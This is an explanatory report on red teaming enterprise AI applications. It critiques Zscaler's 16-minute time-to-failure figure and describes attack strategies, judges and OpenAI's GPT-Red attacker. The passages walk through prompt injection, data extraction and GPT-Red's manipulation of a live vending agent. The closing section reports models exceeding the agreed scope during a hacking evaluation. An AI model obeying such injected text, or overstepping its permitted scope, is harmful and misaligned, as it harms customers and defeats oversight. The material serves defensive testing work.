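# Red-team assessments of enterprise AI systems: time to first critical failure and the comparability of results

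## Enterprise AI applications and what red teams test

A red-team assessment of an AI system is a planned attempt to make the system fail. Testers act as attackers or difficult users, then report what failed. Companies commission these assessments for the AI applications they offer to customers or give to their own staff. These are typically assistants that run on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how the text before it should continue. Some companies hire people to carry out the attacks, while others run a tool that writes and sends them automatically, sometimes many thousands of them. Either way, the target system is the whole deployed application, including its language model, data, filters and user accounts.

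### The parts of an application

A bank might offer a customer-service assistant on its website. A customer logs in, types a question about a card payment and gets an answer in ordinary sentences. The bank rents the model that writes the answer from an AI developer, and many other companies rent the same model. The bank's engineers begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the assistant's job, tone and limits. These instructions tell the assistant to answer questions about the bank's products, give no investment advice and recommend no other bank.

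The model's training data did not include this year's fee table, so the application also searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Tools let the assistant look up a balance, block a lost card or start a refund. Guardrails are filters or checks around the model that block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. For example, one might hold back any reply that contains a full card number. The application also relies on the user's identity and permissions. The bank's software records who logged in and should give the assistant access only to that customer's accounts.

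The system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's message all reach the model as text. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), based on work at Microsoft, reports that language models often fail to tell the operator's instructions from other people's data. Much red teaming exploits this weakness, and how much damage the weakness does depends on the rest of the application.

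Suppose two banks rent the same model and each give it a balance-lookup tool. At both banks, a customer says he is helping his mother with her finances, gives her account number and asks for her balance, and the model calls the tool. The first bank's tool checks the account number against the customer's login, finds no match and returns an error. The second bank gave its assistant a master login to every account and relied on a line in the system prompt to forbid discussing other customers' finances. Its tool returns the mother's balance, so the second bank has a data breach even though the model produced the same output at both banks.

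Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same point with a model that could serve as a creative-writing assistant or summarise patient records, where a mistake would be far more serious. They add that an attack that works on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model will miss flaws elsewhere. In one of their cases, a video-processing application used outdated media software, which let an attacker upload a crafted file and potentially reach the service's internal resources. In another, the testers used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions an application had, planted instructions that made it write a script to run those functions, and then executed the script to extract private user data. Conversing with the model alone would not have produced either result. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes software-security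 guidance, also looks beyond the model in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which covers the model, the way developers have implemented the application around it, the infrastructure, and behaviour while the system runs.

Some red-team assessments test only the language model and not the application built around it. SplxAI, a company that sells an automated red-teaming platform, lets customers connect the platform either to a finished chatbot on a service such as WhatsApp or Slack, or directly to a language model. A run connected directly to the model cannot test the application's permission checks, but both kinds of run produce a report in the same format.

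### Benchmarks, penetration tests and bug bounties

A benchmark tests every system on the same fixed set of questions and produces a score, which makes systems easy to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and argue that red teaming needs much more human effort but can uncover kinds of harm that no existing dataset measures, as well as risks specific to one setting. For example, a public benchmark of dangerous requests will include questions about weapons, but not test whether a bank's assistant can be talked into waiving an overdraft fee. Because red teams write different questions for each target, their results lack the common basis for comparison that a benchmark provides.

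A penetration test is a search for exploitable flaws in software and networks. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry for *penetration testing*, describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. NIST defines a *red team exercise* more broadly, as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes to assess the security of the organisation as well as its systems. *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), a buyers' guide from the testing firm 7ASecurity, applies this contrast to AI. According to the guide, an AI penetration test looks for every possible vulnerability, while AI red teaming simulates a targeted attack to find out whether the defenders detect it and respond.

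Few sellers keep to that usage. An automated tool that runs every kind of attack against a chatbot provides breadth but does not test whether anyone at the bank notices, so by 7ASecurity's definition it performs a penetration test. SplxAI's manual calls the platform's components automated red teaming tools and elsewhere explains how to "pentest" a Slack bot with them. A buyer learns little from the label and has to read what the testers did.

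A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each flaw they find and report. The hunters choose where to look and when to stop, and they have no reason to report the hours in which they found nothing. A bounty programme therefore gives the bank a list of flaws but no failure rate. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) counts *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024)|

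*(Correction: the last, unfinished sentence above is a drafting error and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.)*

How red teaming relates to bounties and penetration tests is still unsettled, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes.

### Where the term came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the red team in American simulations played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency adopted the idea to test classified computer systems. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that a classifier would misread. As chatbots spread after 2022, the team increasingly tested for harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement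 of self-harm. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) likewise described preventing harmful output as a distinctive part of the work.

Commercial tools have since added tests for business rules. NeuralTrust, another vendor, offers probes that check whether an assistant stays within its intended scope and how it handles competing products. Such a test records a failure if the bank's assistant recommends a rival's savings account, even though this involves no security breach or harm. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises and the research literature and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. Majumdar and colleagues object that the practice has also narrowed, because red teams once questioned whether a plan was sound before anyone built it. At the bank, such a team would ask whether an assistant should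 issue refunds at all.

### Three families of weakness

Data leakage occurs when a system discloses information to someone not entitled to it. The bank's assistant might reveal another customer's balance, or a staff-only fraud procedure that the retrieval system had added to its input.

Prompt manipulation covers prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Injection is direct if the user types the text and indirect if the text is in content the system reads, such as the reference line of an incoming payment.

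Policy bypass is behaviour that breaks the deploying company's rules on content, scope or conduct. Investment advice from the bank's assistant would count, even if the advice were sound.

The families overlap, since manipulation is a means and leakage is often its result. Two testers can file the same incident under different headings.

### The vocabulary of a test

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the bank, the attacker might be a customer with a login and a chat window who wants to see a neighbour's transactions. In another threat model, the attacker might be an outsider with no login who can only send a one-cent payment with instructions in the reference line. Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate users who cause a failure by accident. The attack budget is the number of attempts and the amount of time, money and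 access that the testers are allowed.

An attack attempt is one try at one goal, whether in a single message or a conversation. A probe is a group of attempts aimed at one kind of weakness, so the bank's privacy probe would consist of many different requests for other people's data. In SplxAI's *Test Case Parametrization*, each test case combines an attack strategy, a simulated user (either ordinary, or skilled and hostile) and a variation. With five strategies, two kinds of user and ten variations, one request can take a hundred forms.

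The attack strategy is the way an attempt is organised. In a one-shot attack on the bank, the attacker asks for the neighbour's transactions in a single message. In a delayed attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions about card fees and makes the request later in the same conversation. In other strategies, the attacking program uses the results of earlier attempts to rewrite its next prompt.

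A variation changes the form of a request but not its goal. The tester might translate the request, put it in an image, or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that larger models can often read Base64 but smaller ones may not, so an encoded attack may fail on a smaller model. If the bank upgrades to a larger model, it could therefore acquire a weakness that last year's test could not have found.

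The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Automated red teaming typically combines an attacking model, a judge model and the target (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They distinguish it from the criteria it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke company policy. Suppose the assistant replies that it cannot disclose Mr Novak's balance but that his account is in good order. A privacy lawyer would consider this a leak because it confirms that Mr Novak banks there, but a judge that searches for figures would miss it.

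The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. An aggregation rule turns many attempts at one goal into one result. If testers try ten goals fifty times each and exactly one attempt at each goal succeeds, the ASR is 2% by attempts and 100% by goals under a rule that counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. A critical failure is one rated at the highest severity on the tester's own scale, which differs between testers. Time to first failure runs from the start of testing to the first attempt judged a failure of a stated severity.

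In January 2026 the cloud-security company Zscaler (2026) reported a median of 16 minutes to the first critical failure in the enterprise AI systems it had tested. Suppose the bank's own testers needed three hours. The bank's assistant may be more robust, or its testers may have sent fewer messages a minute, started with harder goals or reserved the word "critical" for more serious failures. What would one need to know about the two tests to interpret the 16 minutes, or to compare them with the three hours?

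## The report of a 16-minute median time to first critical failure

The 16-minute median comes from a four-page case study in Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026). Zscaler's main business is inspecting companies' web traffic, and much of the report draws on that traffic to count how often employees use ChatGPT, Grammarly and similar services. The case study instead covers attacks on enterprises' AI applications.

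The testers made more than 222,000 attacks in more than 25 "enterprise environments". Zscaler says about 199,000 of these "completed successfully without error". This appears to mean only that the attack ran and the application returned a usable reply, whatever the reply contained, not that 90% of the attacks achieved their aim. In Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming Reports*, the manual for a similar product, attacks that end in errors do not count towards the success rate. Zscaler does not say whether its percentages leave out the roughly 23,000 attacks that ended in errors. If a guardrail stopped some of those attacks by cutting the connection, leaving them out would remove successful defences from the results.

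Half of the systems had a critical failure within 16 minutes, and 90% had one within 1 hour 27 minutes. The fastest failed after one second. Every system had at least one critical vulnerability, and the first test found one in 72% of enterprises.

### What the probes tested

Zscaler does not name the tool that produced these data, but it was very likely the company's automated product, Zscaler AI Red Teaming, or SplxAI's version of it. Zscaler had recently bought SplxAI, according to Granosa (2026) in *Top 7 Requirements for Effective AI Red Teaming*, a post on Zscaler's blog. Zscaler's brochure for the product, *Secure the full lifecycle of your AI applications*, describes nine probes with the same names as those in the case study and uses the same four risk domains. Several of the attack strategies, such as Tree of Attack and Delayed Attack, also have the same names in SplxAI's manual.

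On that assumption, the brochure explains what the failure rates in the case study refer to.

| Probe | Failure rate | What the probe tests | Risk domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 49% | Whether the application uses prejudiced language about race, gender, religion or age | Safety |
| Off topic | 47% | Whether a user can draw it into irrelevant or sensitive discussions | Business alignment |
| Manipulation | 45% | Whether it resists deceptive prompts that encourage users to do something harmful or disclose sensitive information | Security |
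| Competitor check | 45% | Whether it promotes a competitor or sends users there | Business alignment |
| Intentional misuse | 44% | Whether a user can exploit it for purposes its owner did not intend | Business alignment |
| Q&A | 44% | Whether its answers match a list of expected answers that the customer uploads | Hallucination and trustworthiness |
| URL check | 43% | Whether the web addresses it gives are valid | Hallucination and trustworthiness |
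| URL check, one shot | 36% | No separate description | No separate description |
| Privacy violation | 33% | Whether it refuses to help with surveillance, data theft, doxxing or location tracking | Safety |
| Phishing | 30% | Whether it blocks attempts to trick users out of logins or payment details | Security |

Zscaler places only manipulation and phishing in its security domain. The Q&A probe need not involve an attack, because the tool asks questions from a spreadsheet and checks the answers. The bank's assistant would fail if it quoted last year's overdraft fee. Later sections discuss whether a wrong fee or an off-topic answer should be rated critical. Zscaler does not say which probes can produce a critical failure, so readers cannot tell whether the failure a typical system reached after 16 minutes was a leaked customer record or a dead link.

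The 33% for privacy violation is especially easy to misunderstand. In the case study, Zscaler cites the privacy and phishing probes as evidence that attackers can coerce models into exposing sensitive data. But under the brochure's definition, the bank's assistant would fail the privacy probe by explaining how to track a spouse's phone, even if it disclosed no one's information. The brochure describes separate probes for leaks (Context Leakage, Data Exfiltration and Personally Identifiable Information), none of which is among the ten in the case study. If Zscaler ranked all its probes and printed the top ten, the assistant failed each leak probe no more than 30% of the time.

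Zscaler's list of "successful exploits" also mixes attacks with ordinary errors. One of its four categories is "RAG poisoning and trust failures". Poisoning means planting malicious material where the application will retrieve it. But the evidence Zscaler cites includes RAG precision, which in the brochure is a test of whether the application retrieves and uses company information accurately. An application can fail that test without being attacked.

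### Which attack strategies worked

One-shot attacks had a failure rate of 60%, while the other seven strategies had rates from 10% to 52%. Zscaler concludes that the most effective attacks are often the least complex.

That conclusion holds only if each strategy faced similar goals and targets. According to SplxAI's manual, its probes use different variations and strategies depending on the target, including the target's industry. The tool may therefore have used one-shot attacks for things that need only one message, such as asking for a link, and kept gradual escalation for requests that models usually refuse. One-shot attacks would then have the highest failure rate even if escalation worked better on every goal.

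The probe table allows one comparison within a single kind of weakness, and it counts against the idea that simpler probes work better. The URL check had a failure rate of 43%, while its one-shot version had 36%. This is weak evidence, because Zscaler does not explain how the two versions differ.

### Terms that Zscaler leaves undefined

The most important missing definition is of "critical". Zscaler gives no severity scale in the case study and does not describe the judge. Its brochure puts false positives "below 0.5% on average" but does not explain how Zscaler measured them. Even an error rate that low would matter to the claim that every system had a critical vulnerability. If 25 enterprises shared the 199,000 completed attempts equally, each faced about 8,000. A 0.5% false positive rate across those attempts would produce about 40 false positives per enterprise, and a single one rated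 critical would be enough to count a sound system as critically vulnerable.

Zscaler does not say what counts as a "system" either, or how many it tested. Some may have been bare language models, which SplxAI's platform can also test. Others may have been unfinished systems, which companies scan expecting them to fail. Zscaler's *Uncover vunerabilities [sic] in your enterprise AI apps* recommends using the tool both before and after deployment.

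The starting point of the clock is also unspecified. It could be when the customer connects the application, when the scan begins or when the first message is sent. The tool adjusts to the target's rate limits, which cap how many requests an application accepts in a given period. A weak application with a low limit could therefore take longer to fail than a stronger one that accepts hundreds of messages a minute.

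Zscaler also does not explain how it chose the enterprises or when it ran the tests. They may all have been customers of the tool or companies considering buying it. Companies that ask for a test may have weaker systems than average, or they may be unusually careful, so it is unclear in which direction the sample is biased. Zscaler nevertheless calls critical failures "universal traits of enterprise AI systems today".

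Zscaler's accounts differ on who did the testing. The case study refers to "platform data" and "full adversarial scans", and the press release to "controlled scans". *ThreatLabz AI Security 2026* (2026), Zscaler's edition for executives in Australia and New Zealand, repeats the times but attributes them in a footnote to simulations by "ethical hackers". In 16 minutes, a person might type a few dozen messages, whereas a program can send thousands.

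### What counts as the first test

The meaning of the claim that 72% of enterprises failed the first test depends on what counts as a test. If a test were a single message, 72% of enterprises would have had a critical failure almost at once, because an assistant normally replies within seconds. If each enterprise also had only one system, the median time to first critical failure would be a few seconds, not 16 minutes.

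The figures could be reconciled if enterprises had several systems each, but the system tested first in each enterprise would then have to be much weaker than those tested after it, and it is hard to see why. With 25 enterprises and 100 systems, for example, 72% would be 18 enterprises, in each of which one system failed on its first message. The other 82 systems could have taken much longer, which would allow a 16-minute median.

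Zscaler also writes in the case study that a single prompt triggered a high-severity issue "in several instances", which would be an odd way to describe nearly three-quarters of the enterprises.

The figures are easier to reconcile if a test is a whole scan. SplxAI's *Getting Started* defines a "test run" as one or more probes that the platform runs in sequence. If the bank's first scan lasts three hours and finds a critical failure after 16 minutes, the bank has failed its first test and its time to first failure is 16 minutes. But Zscaler then has no basis for adding that most organisations "fail immediately" and do not need hours of testing, because the first test may last for hours.

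On the scan reading, the first scan would have found nothing critical in 28% of enterprises, and a later one must have done so, because every system eventually failed. Yet 90% of systems failed within 87 minutes. Perhaps the scans were short, or the clock ran only during scans and not between them. The clock may also have restarted with each scan, in which case a system that survived Monday's scan and failed 10 minutes into Friday's would have a time of 10 minutes.

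A "test" could also mean a single probe. Both numbers would fit if the first probe took 20 minutes, but the 72% would then depend on which probe the tool ran first.

### Checking the figures

Zscaler separately breaks down the issues by risk domain. It found security issues in 64 "pairs" (67.3684%), safety issues in 61 (64.2105%), business alignment issues in 57 (60.0%), hallucination and trust issues in 40 (42.1053%) and issues in custom tests in 18 (18.9474%). The counts and percentages are consistent, as they all imply a total of 95 pairs.

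Zscaler doesn't define "pair". It might mean an enterprise and one of its applications, which would make 95 systems, or an application and one scan of it, which would make fewer than 95. The five counts add up to 240, so the average pair had problems in about two and a half domains.

It is also unclear how many pairs went through each kind of test. Custom tests exist only where a customer has written some. If 20 of the 95 pairs had custom tests, the 18 failures would be a 90% failure rate, and the published 19% would mostly reflect how few customers used the feature. The same could apply to the other domains, so the percentages can't be used to rank the domains by how easily they fail.

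The sample sizes for the attack strategies are harder to interpret. The text embedded in the PDF has the label "n=135443" for each of the eight strategies. Eight samples of that size would total 1,083,544 attempts, almost five times the 222,000 that Zscaler reports. Equal samples would also contradict its statement that one-shot attacks had the largest sample. The number may be the total for the whole chart, repeated by mistake, in which case the chart leaves out about 64,000 of the completed attempts. However, embedded text does not always match what a chart displays, so the labels alone do not prove that Zscaler published an error.

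Zscaler also charts failure rates for each variation with at least 50 attempts, which is a low threshold. If 25 of 50 independent attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The chart does not show which variations were near the threshold, so small differences between variations mean little.

The report's methodology page covers only web traffic, so it does not help with any of this. It describes 989.3 billion transactions between users and AI services, which came from about 9,000 organisations according to the press release. The size of that dataset has no bearing on the 16-minute median.

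In February 2026 Zscaler added a correction to the press release, changing the growth in AI traffic from 91% to 83%. The original figure still appears in the Infosecurity Magazine headline *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%*. The correction does not mention the red-team results.

### How the claim changed in retelling

The case study gives a median time of 16 minutes to the first critical failure, but the report's key findings state that most enterprise AI systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes". A median of 16 minutes means that half of the systems failed within that time, not most. A breach also normally means that someone got in or took something, whereas a failed probe may mean only a dead link.

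Press accounts exaggerated the claim further. TechRadar's *How secure is your business really?* gave the figures for AI systems correctly but opened by saying that many businesses can be breached in less than two hours. Zscaler's Australian and New Zealand edition called 16 minutes the median in one place, but elsewhere said that testers identify critical vulnerabilities "in as little as 16 minutes". That wording implies that 16 minutes was the shortest time, which was actually one second.

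On 24 July 2026, the trade article *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) linked the numbers to a different exercise. It reported that Zscaler had spent 90 days using frontier models, the most capable AI models available, to assess dozens of real enterprise environments. It gave a median of 16 minutes to the first critical security failure and said that 90% of environments were compromised in under 90 minutes, but in January those had been the results for AI applications.

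### Zscaler's frontier AI readiness exercise

Zscaler's *Frontier AI Readiness Report* (2026) describes assessments of "hundreds" of organisations in the first half of 2026, 32% of them Fortune 500 companies. The assessors examined what each organisation exposed to the internet and how it had configured its security controls, then scored it out of 100 across five categories: hiding from attack, limiting how far an intruder can get, governing AI use, protecting data, and using decoys to catch intruders. Scores ranged from 17 to 60, with an average of 37. AI governance scored lowest, averaging 2.1 points out of 20, and Zscaler found that none of the organisations had identity-based authentication for its AI systems.

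This scoring method does not measure how long a system takes to fail. Zscaler also writes that it did not apply frontier AI to the organisations' environments. It says it tested the models on its own infrastructure, used the results to design the assessment, and imitated the same methods with "similarly effective models". Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Report*, a blog post from August 2026, likewise says that the company did not use the models on any live enterprise data except its own.

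Other passages are harder to reconcile with this. In its methodology section, Zscaler says that an "Opus engine", apparently Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, checked and ranked the weaknesses found on organisations' internet-facing systems. That would mean a frontier model analysed findings about other companies, though not that it attacked them. On the page for its webinar *90 Days With Frontier AI*, Zscaler says that the team ran assessments across "dozens" of enterprises, "operating the same way an adversary would". Someone who had read only that page could reasonably have described the exercise as Underhill did.

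Zscaler's readiness report also places the 16-minute figure alongside a seven-step attack exercise. In it, an intruder exploits a flaw in an exposed VPN appliance (a device that lets staff connect from outside), steals a login, moves through internal applications, reaches an unprotected AI service and takes data out. Below the last step is the label "Total time from initial scan to exfiltration". The next sentence instead gives the median time to first critical failure for enterprise AI systems in "internal adversarial testing", which was 16 minutes. That figure measures the time to a chatbot's first bad answer, so it cannot be used as the time needed to steal data through a VPN.

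The dates are also evidence against the link. Zscaler published the 16-minute figure on 27 January, but according to the August post, the readiness work began three months earlier, in about May. The new exercise could have produced the same median, but the readiness report, the blog post and the webinar page do not report a second measurement. Underhill quotes an email from Zscaler's security chief, Deepen Desai, but none of the quoted passages mentions the 16 minutes, so the article does not show where the connection came from.

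The only intrusion that Zscaler times from beginning to end is a scenario it describes as hypothetical, which opens the August post. By 9:14, the attackers have got in through the VPN. They reach the research data soon after 9:22 and have repeated the whole sequence through nine other entry points by 9:33.

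## Running an assessment from scope to findings

The 16 minutes in Zscaler's case study cover only the time when attacks are running. Before that, someone has to decide what to attack, with what access and towards what goals. Afterwards, someone has to check the apparent failures, rate them and test whether the repairs work.

Red-team assessments have no standard procedure. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes four typical steps but no fixed formula. People can do all the work themselves or use automated tools, and they can run an assessment once or at several points in a system's life. For the bank's assistant, the work might fall into eight steps: agree the scope and threat model, decide what access the testers get, write the attack goals, generate attempts, run them, judge the outputs, reproduce and rate the findings, then fix the flaws and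 retest. The result depends on the testers' choices at each step as well as on the quality of the assistant.

### Scope and threat model

The bank first decides which attackers and which parts of the application the test will cover. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to hiring people to break into a bank vault. The bank would give the testers lockpicks and rope if it were worried about burglars, or personnel files if it were worried about a persuasive liar. Testers with only lockpicks will learn little about whether an employee would open the vault for a stranger.

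Likewise, if the bank defines the attacker only as a customer with a login, the testers may never try the payment reference line. They could find nothing wrong while that route stays open.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the damage an attacker could do and working backwards to how they could do it. If the damage is a fraudulent refund, the testers would ask which tool issues refunds, what it checks and whose text can reach it. Testers who start from a catalogue of jailbreaks might spend the week on minor failures, such as getting the assistant to swear. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* warns buyers about such superficial "jailbreak-only" services.

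Bullwinkel and colleagues based their advice on more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the targets were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, which are assistants inside other software. About three-quarters of the targets were therefore products built around a model.

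Three of the review's eight lessons concern whole systems. One is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Another is that attackers do not need to compute gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal numbers and show how to change an input to get a different output. Computing them requires full access to the model, which commercial systems rarely give, and hand-written prompts often work just as well, especially when combined with flaws elsewhere in the system. The third is that language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private information in its input.

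For the bank, this is a reason to include the balance-lookup tool and its permission checks in the scope.

### What the testers can see

The bank also decides how much access to give. Testers who have only the public chat window know only what any visitor knows and must discover the assistant's rules by provoking refusals. A test account lets them log in as a customer. Two are better, because the testers can use one to ask for the other's transactions and will recognise a leak when they see it. If they have the system prompt, they can aim an attempt at each rule in turn. If they have the source code, they could find a master login to every account before sending any messages.

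Giving testers more access usually produces more findings in the same time, but the bank learns less about how hard an outsider would have to work. A time to first failure therefore means little unless the testers state what access they had at the start.

### Goals and attempts

"Obtain the amount of test customer B's last card payment" is a better attack goal than "Make the assistant leak data" because the testers know the right answer. People can disagree about whether an attempt achieved the vaguer goal.

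Commercial tools often supply the goals. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the documentation for an automated testing product, describes ready-made goals for each category of risk and others that the tool generates from a company's list of prohibited actions. It separates prohibited actions from those that need a person's approval or a warning and confirmation. A refund at the bank might need approval, so the assistant would fail only if it issued one without asking. Ready-made goals save work but, like benchmark questions, leave out the bank's own rules. The same assistant will also have a higher failure rate if most of the goals are easy to achieve.

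The testers then need prompts to send to the target. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and found two main designs. Benchmark-style tools, such as NVIDIA's Garak, send a fixed set of prompts, so they are quick but cannot adapt to the target's responses. Evaluation harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, provide a testing framework to which testers add their own data and code. Some tools, including Microsoft's PyRIT, also use one AI system to attack another.

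### The automated attack loop

An automated attacker of this kind works in a loop. For example, the goal might be to obtain test customer B's last card payment while logged in as test customer A. An attacking model receives the goal and a description of the assistant, then writes a message to the assistant. A judge model scores the assistant's reply, perhaps giving 1 out of 10 for a flat refusal and 4 for confirming that B is a customer. The attacking model receives the reply and the score, then writes its next attempt. The loop ends when the judge declares success or the attack budget runs out.

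The judge's scores guide the attacking model's search, so a scoring error affects which attacks it tries as well as the final count. If the judge gives high scores to polite but empty replies, the attacking model will keep trying to elicit them, and a weak assistant may pass.

The attack strategy determines how the program uses its attempts. A one-shot attack sends one message per attempt. A multi-turn attack approaches its goal gradually over several messages, so it may get past a guardrail that checks each message separately. In a branching attack, the program writes several versions of a message, keeps those with the best scores and develops them further. If it starts with five versions, then twice keeps the best two and writes five new versions of each, it sends 25 messages for one goal.

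Two programs that send the same number of messages can also get different results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same attacking model with the same number of queries to the target. The model either made independent attempts or saw the results of its earlier attempts before writing the next one. More queries helped in both cases, but the model succeeded on more test cases when it saw its earlier results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

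### OpenAI's GPT-Red

Many automated attackers are ordinary language models instructed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (15 July 2026) describes a model that the company trained specifically for the job through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models improve by competing. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still completing their task. It started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage (training by reward) of its recent main models.

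In prompt-injection exercises, GPT-Red could change only something a realistic attacker might control, such as one search result, an email or a few unimportant files. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these limits. GPT-Red could try drafts on the target before submitting a final attack, and it often had access to the probabilities the target had assigned to each piece of text, which a customer using the bank's chat window would not see.

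When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training it against many defenders encouraged attacks aimed at the particular weaknesses of each. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. A set of attacks that defeated one bank's assistant may therefore be a poor test of another's.

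According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that the public cannot access its attack capabilities. A bank that uses an OpenAI model may benefit from OpenAI's use of GPT-Red on that model, but still has to test its own tools and permissions.

### What people find and what automation finds

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* notes that manual testing is slow and needs skilled staff. An automated program can send more requests, trying dozens of variations of each one in an afternoon.

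GPT-Red also succeeded more often than people. OpenAI tested it on a replica of a contest in which people had tried to plant malicious instructions for AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

That gap is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, and did much better when it could practise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that open contests attract many inexperienced entrants, whose average success rate can understate what skilled attackers achieve. Automated attackers also often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do. Experience varies among practitioners as well. More than half of those interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* had been red teaming for less than a year.

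Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied a larger group of users, 1,674 people who made 214,271 attempts at 30 hacking puzzles run by the security company Dreadnode. When users applied some automation to a puzzle, they solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% when they worked only by hand. However, the method of sorting sessions probably favoured automation. Its initial rules labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so a user who gave up after three tries would usually count as a manual failure. People who write scripts may also be more skilled or more persistent. In 54% of the cases counted as automated, the user had also worked by hand.

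A bank planning a test can learn more from the differences between puzzles. Automation generally did best on puzzles that required a systematic search through many possibilities. People sometimes did better when a puzzle called for an original idea, and they were sometimes quicker.

CSET argues that generative AI struggles with creativity, which red teaming requires. GPT-Red is evidence against this as a general rule. An early version discovered an attack in which planted text imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. The attack was new to OpenAI, although other researchers found it at about the same time. But Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red its goals and usually specified where its attack would go. They acknowledge that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

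Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people to do the work that depends on specialist knowledge, familiarity with other cultures or emotional judgement. For example, they examined how a chatbot responded to users in distress. Suppose a widow asks the bank's assistant how to close her husband's account, and it offers him a new credit card. An automated judge that searches for account numbers would pass the reply, but a person would see what was wrong with it.

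Microsoft recommends using automated tools to find possible problems and experts to analyse them. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) cautions that poorly designed automation could leave people with fewer chances to develop the skills it depends on.

### Test copies and live systems

The bank's live assistant can block cards and issue refunds, so thousands of attacks on it could harm customers. Microsoft's *Configure AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry* describes runs in non-production or controlled environments, where they do not affect end users. In its product documentation, Microsoft recommends a "purple environment", a non-production system with resources like those of the live one.

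A copy may lack some of the live system's defences. Suppose the live assistant locks an account after 20 blocked messages. An attacker who needs 500 blocked messages to perfect an attack would need 25 accounts on the live system, but only one on a copy without that rule. The live system may also limit the number of messages per minute, and the bank's fraud staff may notice the pattern and intervene. Without these defences, the testers measure how the assistant holds up against an attacker whom nobody interrupts. Wallace and colleagues say that one of their own evaluations inflated success rates because it left out the protections that surround the model in a real product.

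Other differences can hide failures. If the engineers give the copy's balance tool access to only a few invented customers, the testers may never discover that the live tool has a master login. The simulated tools in Microsoft's product can retrieve synthetic data but cannot imitate the other things a real tool does. The product's test for leaks of sensitive data covers only single messages in English and looks for text in a recognisable format. It could miss an attack spread over several messages, or a reply that confirms Mr Novak is a customer without giving his balance.

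A copy can also help an attacker prepare for the real system. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a close simulation of Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and achieved all three goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider could build a rough copy of the bank's assistant because anyone can rent the same model. They would have to guess the system prompt and the tools.

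An automated attacker can be difficult to keep inside the copy. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute had identified 19 events during an evaluation of models' hacking skills in a controlled imitation of real-world networks. In some of these events, models had gone beyond the agreed scope. Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank that uses a capable attacking model should therefore block the model's route to other systems, because telling it to stay away from them may not be enough.

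### From suspicious output to finding

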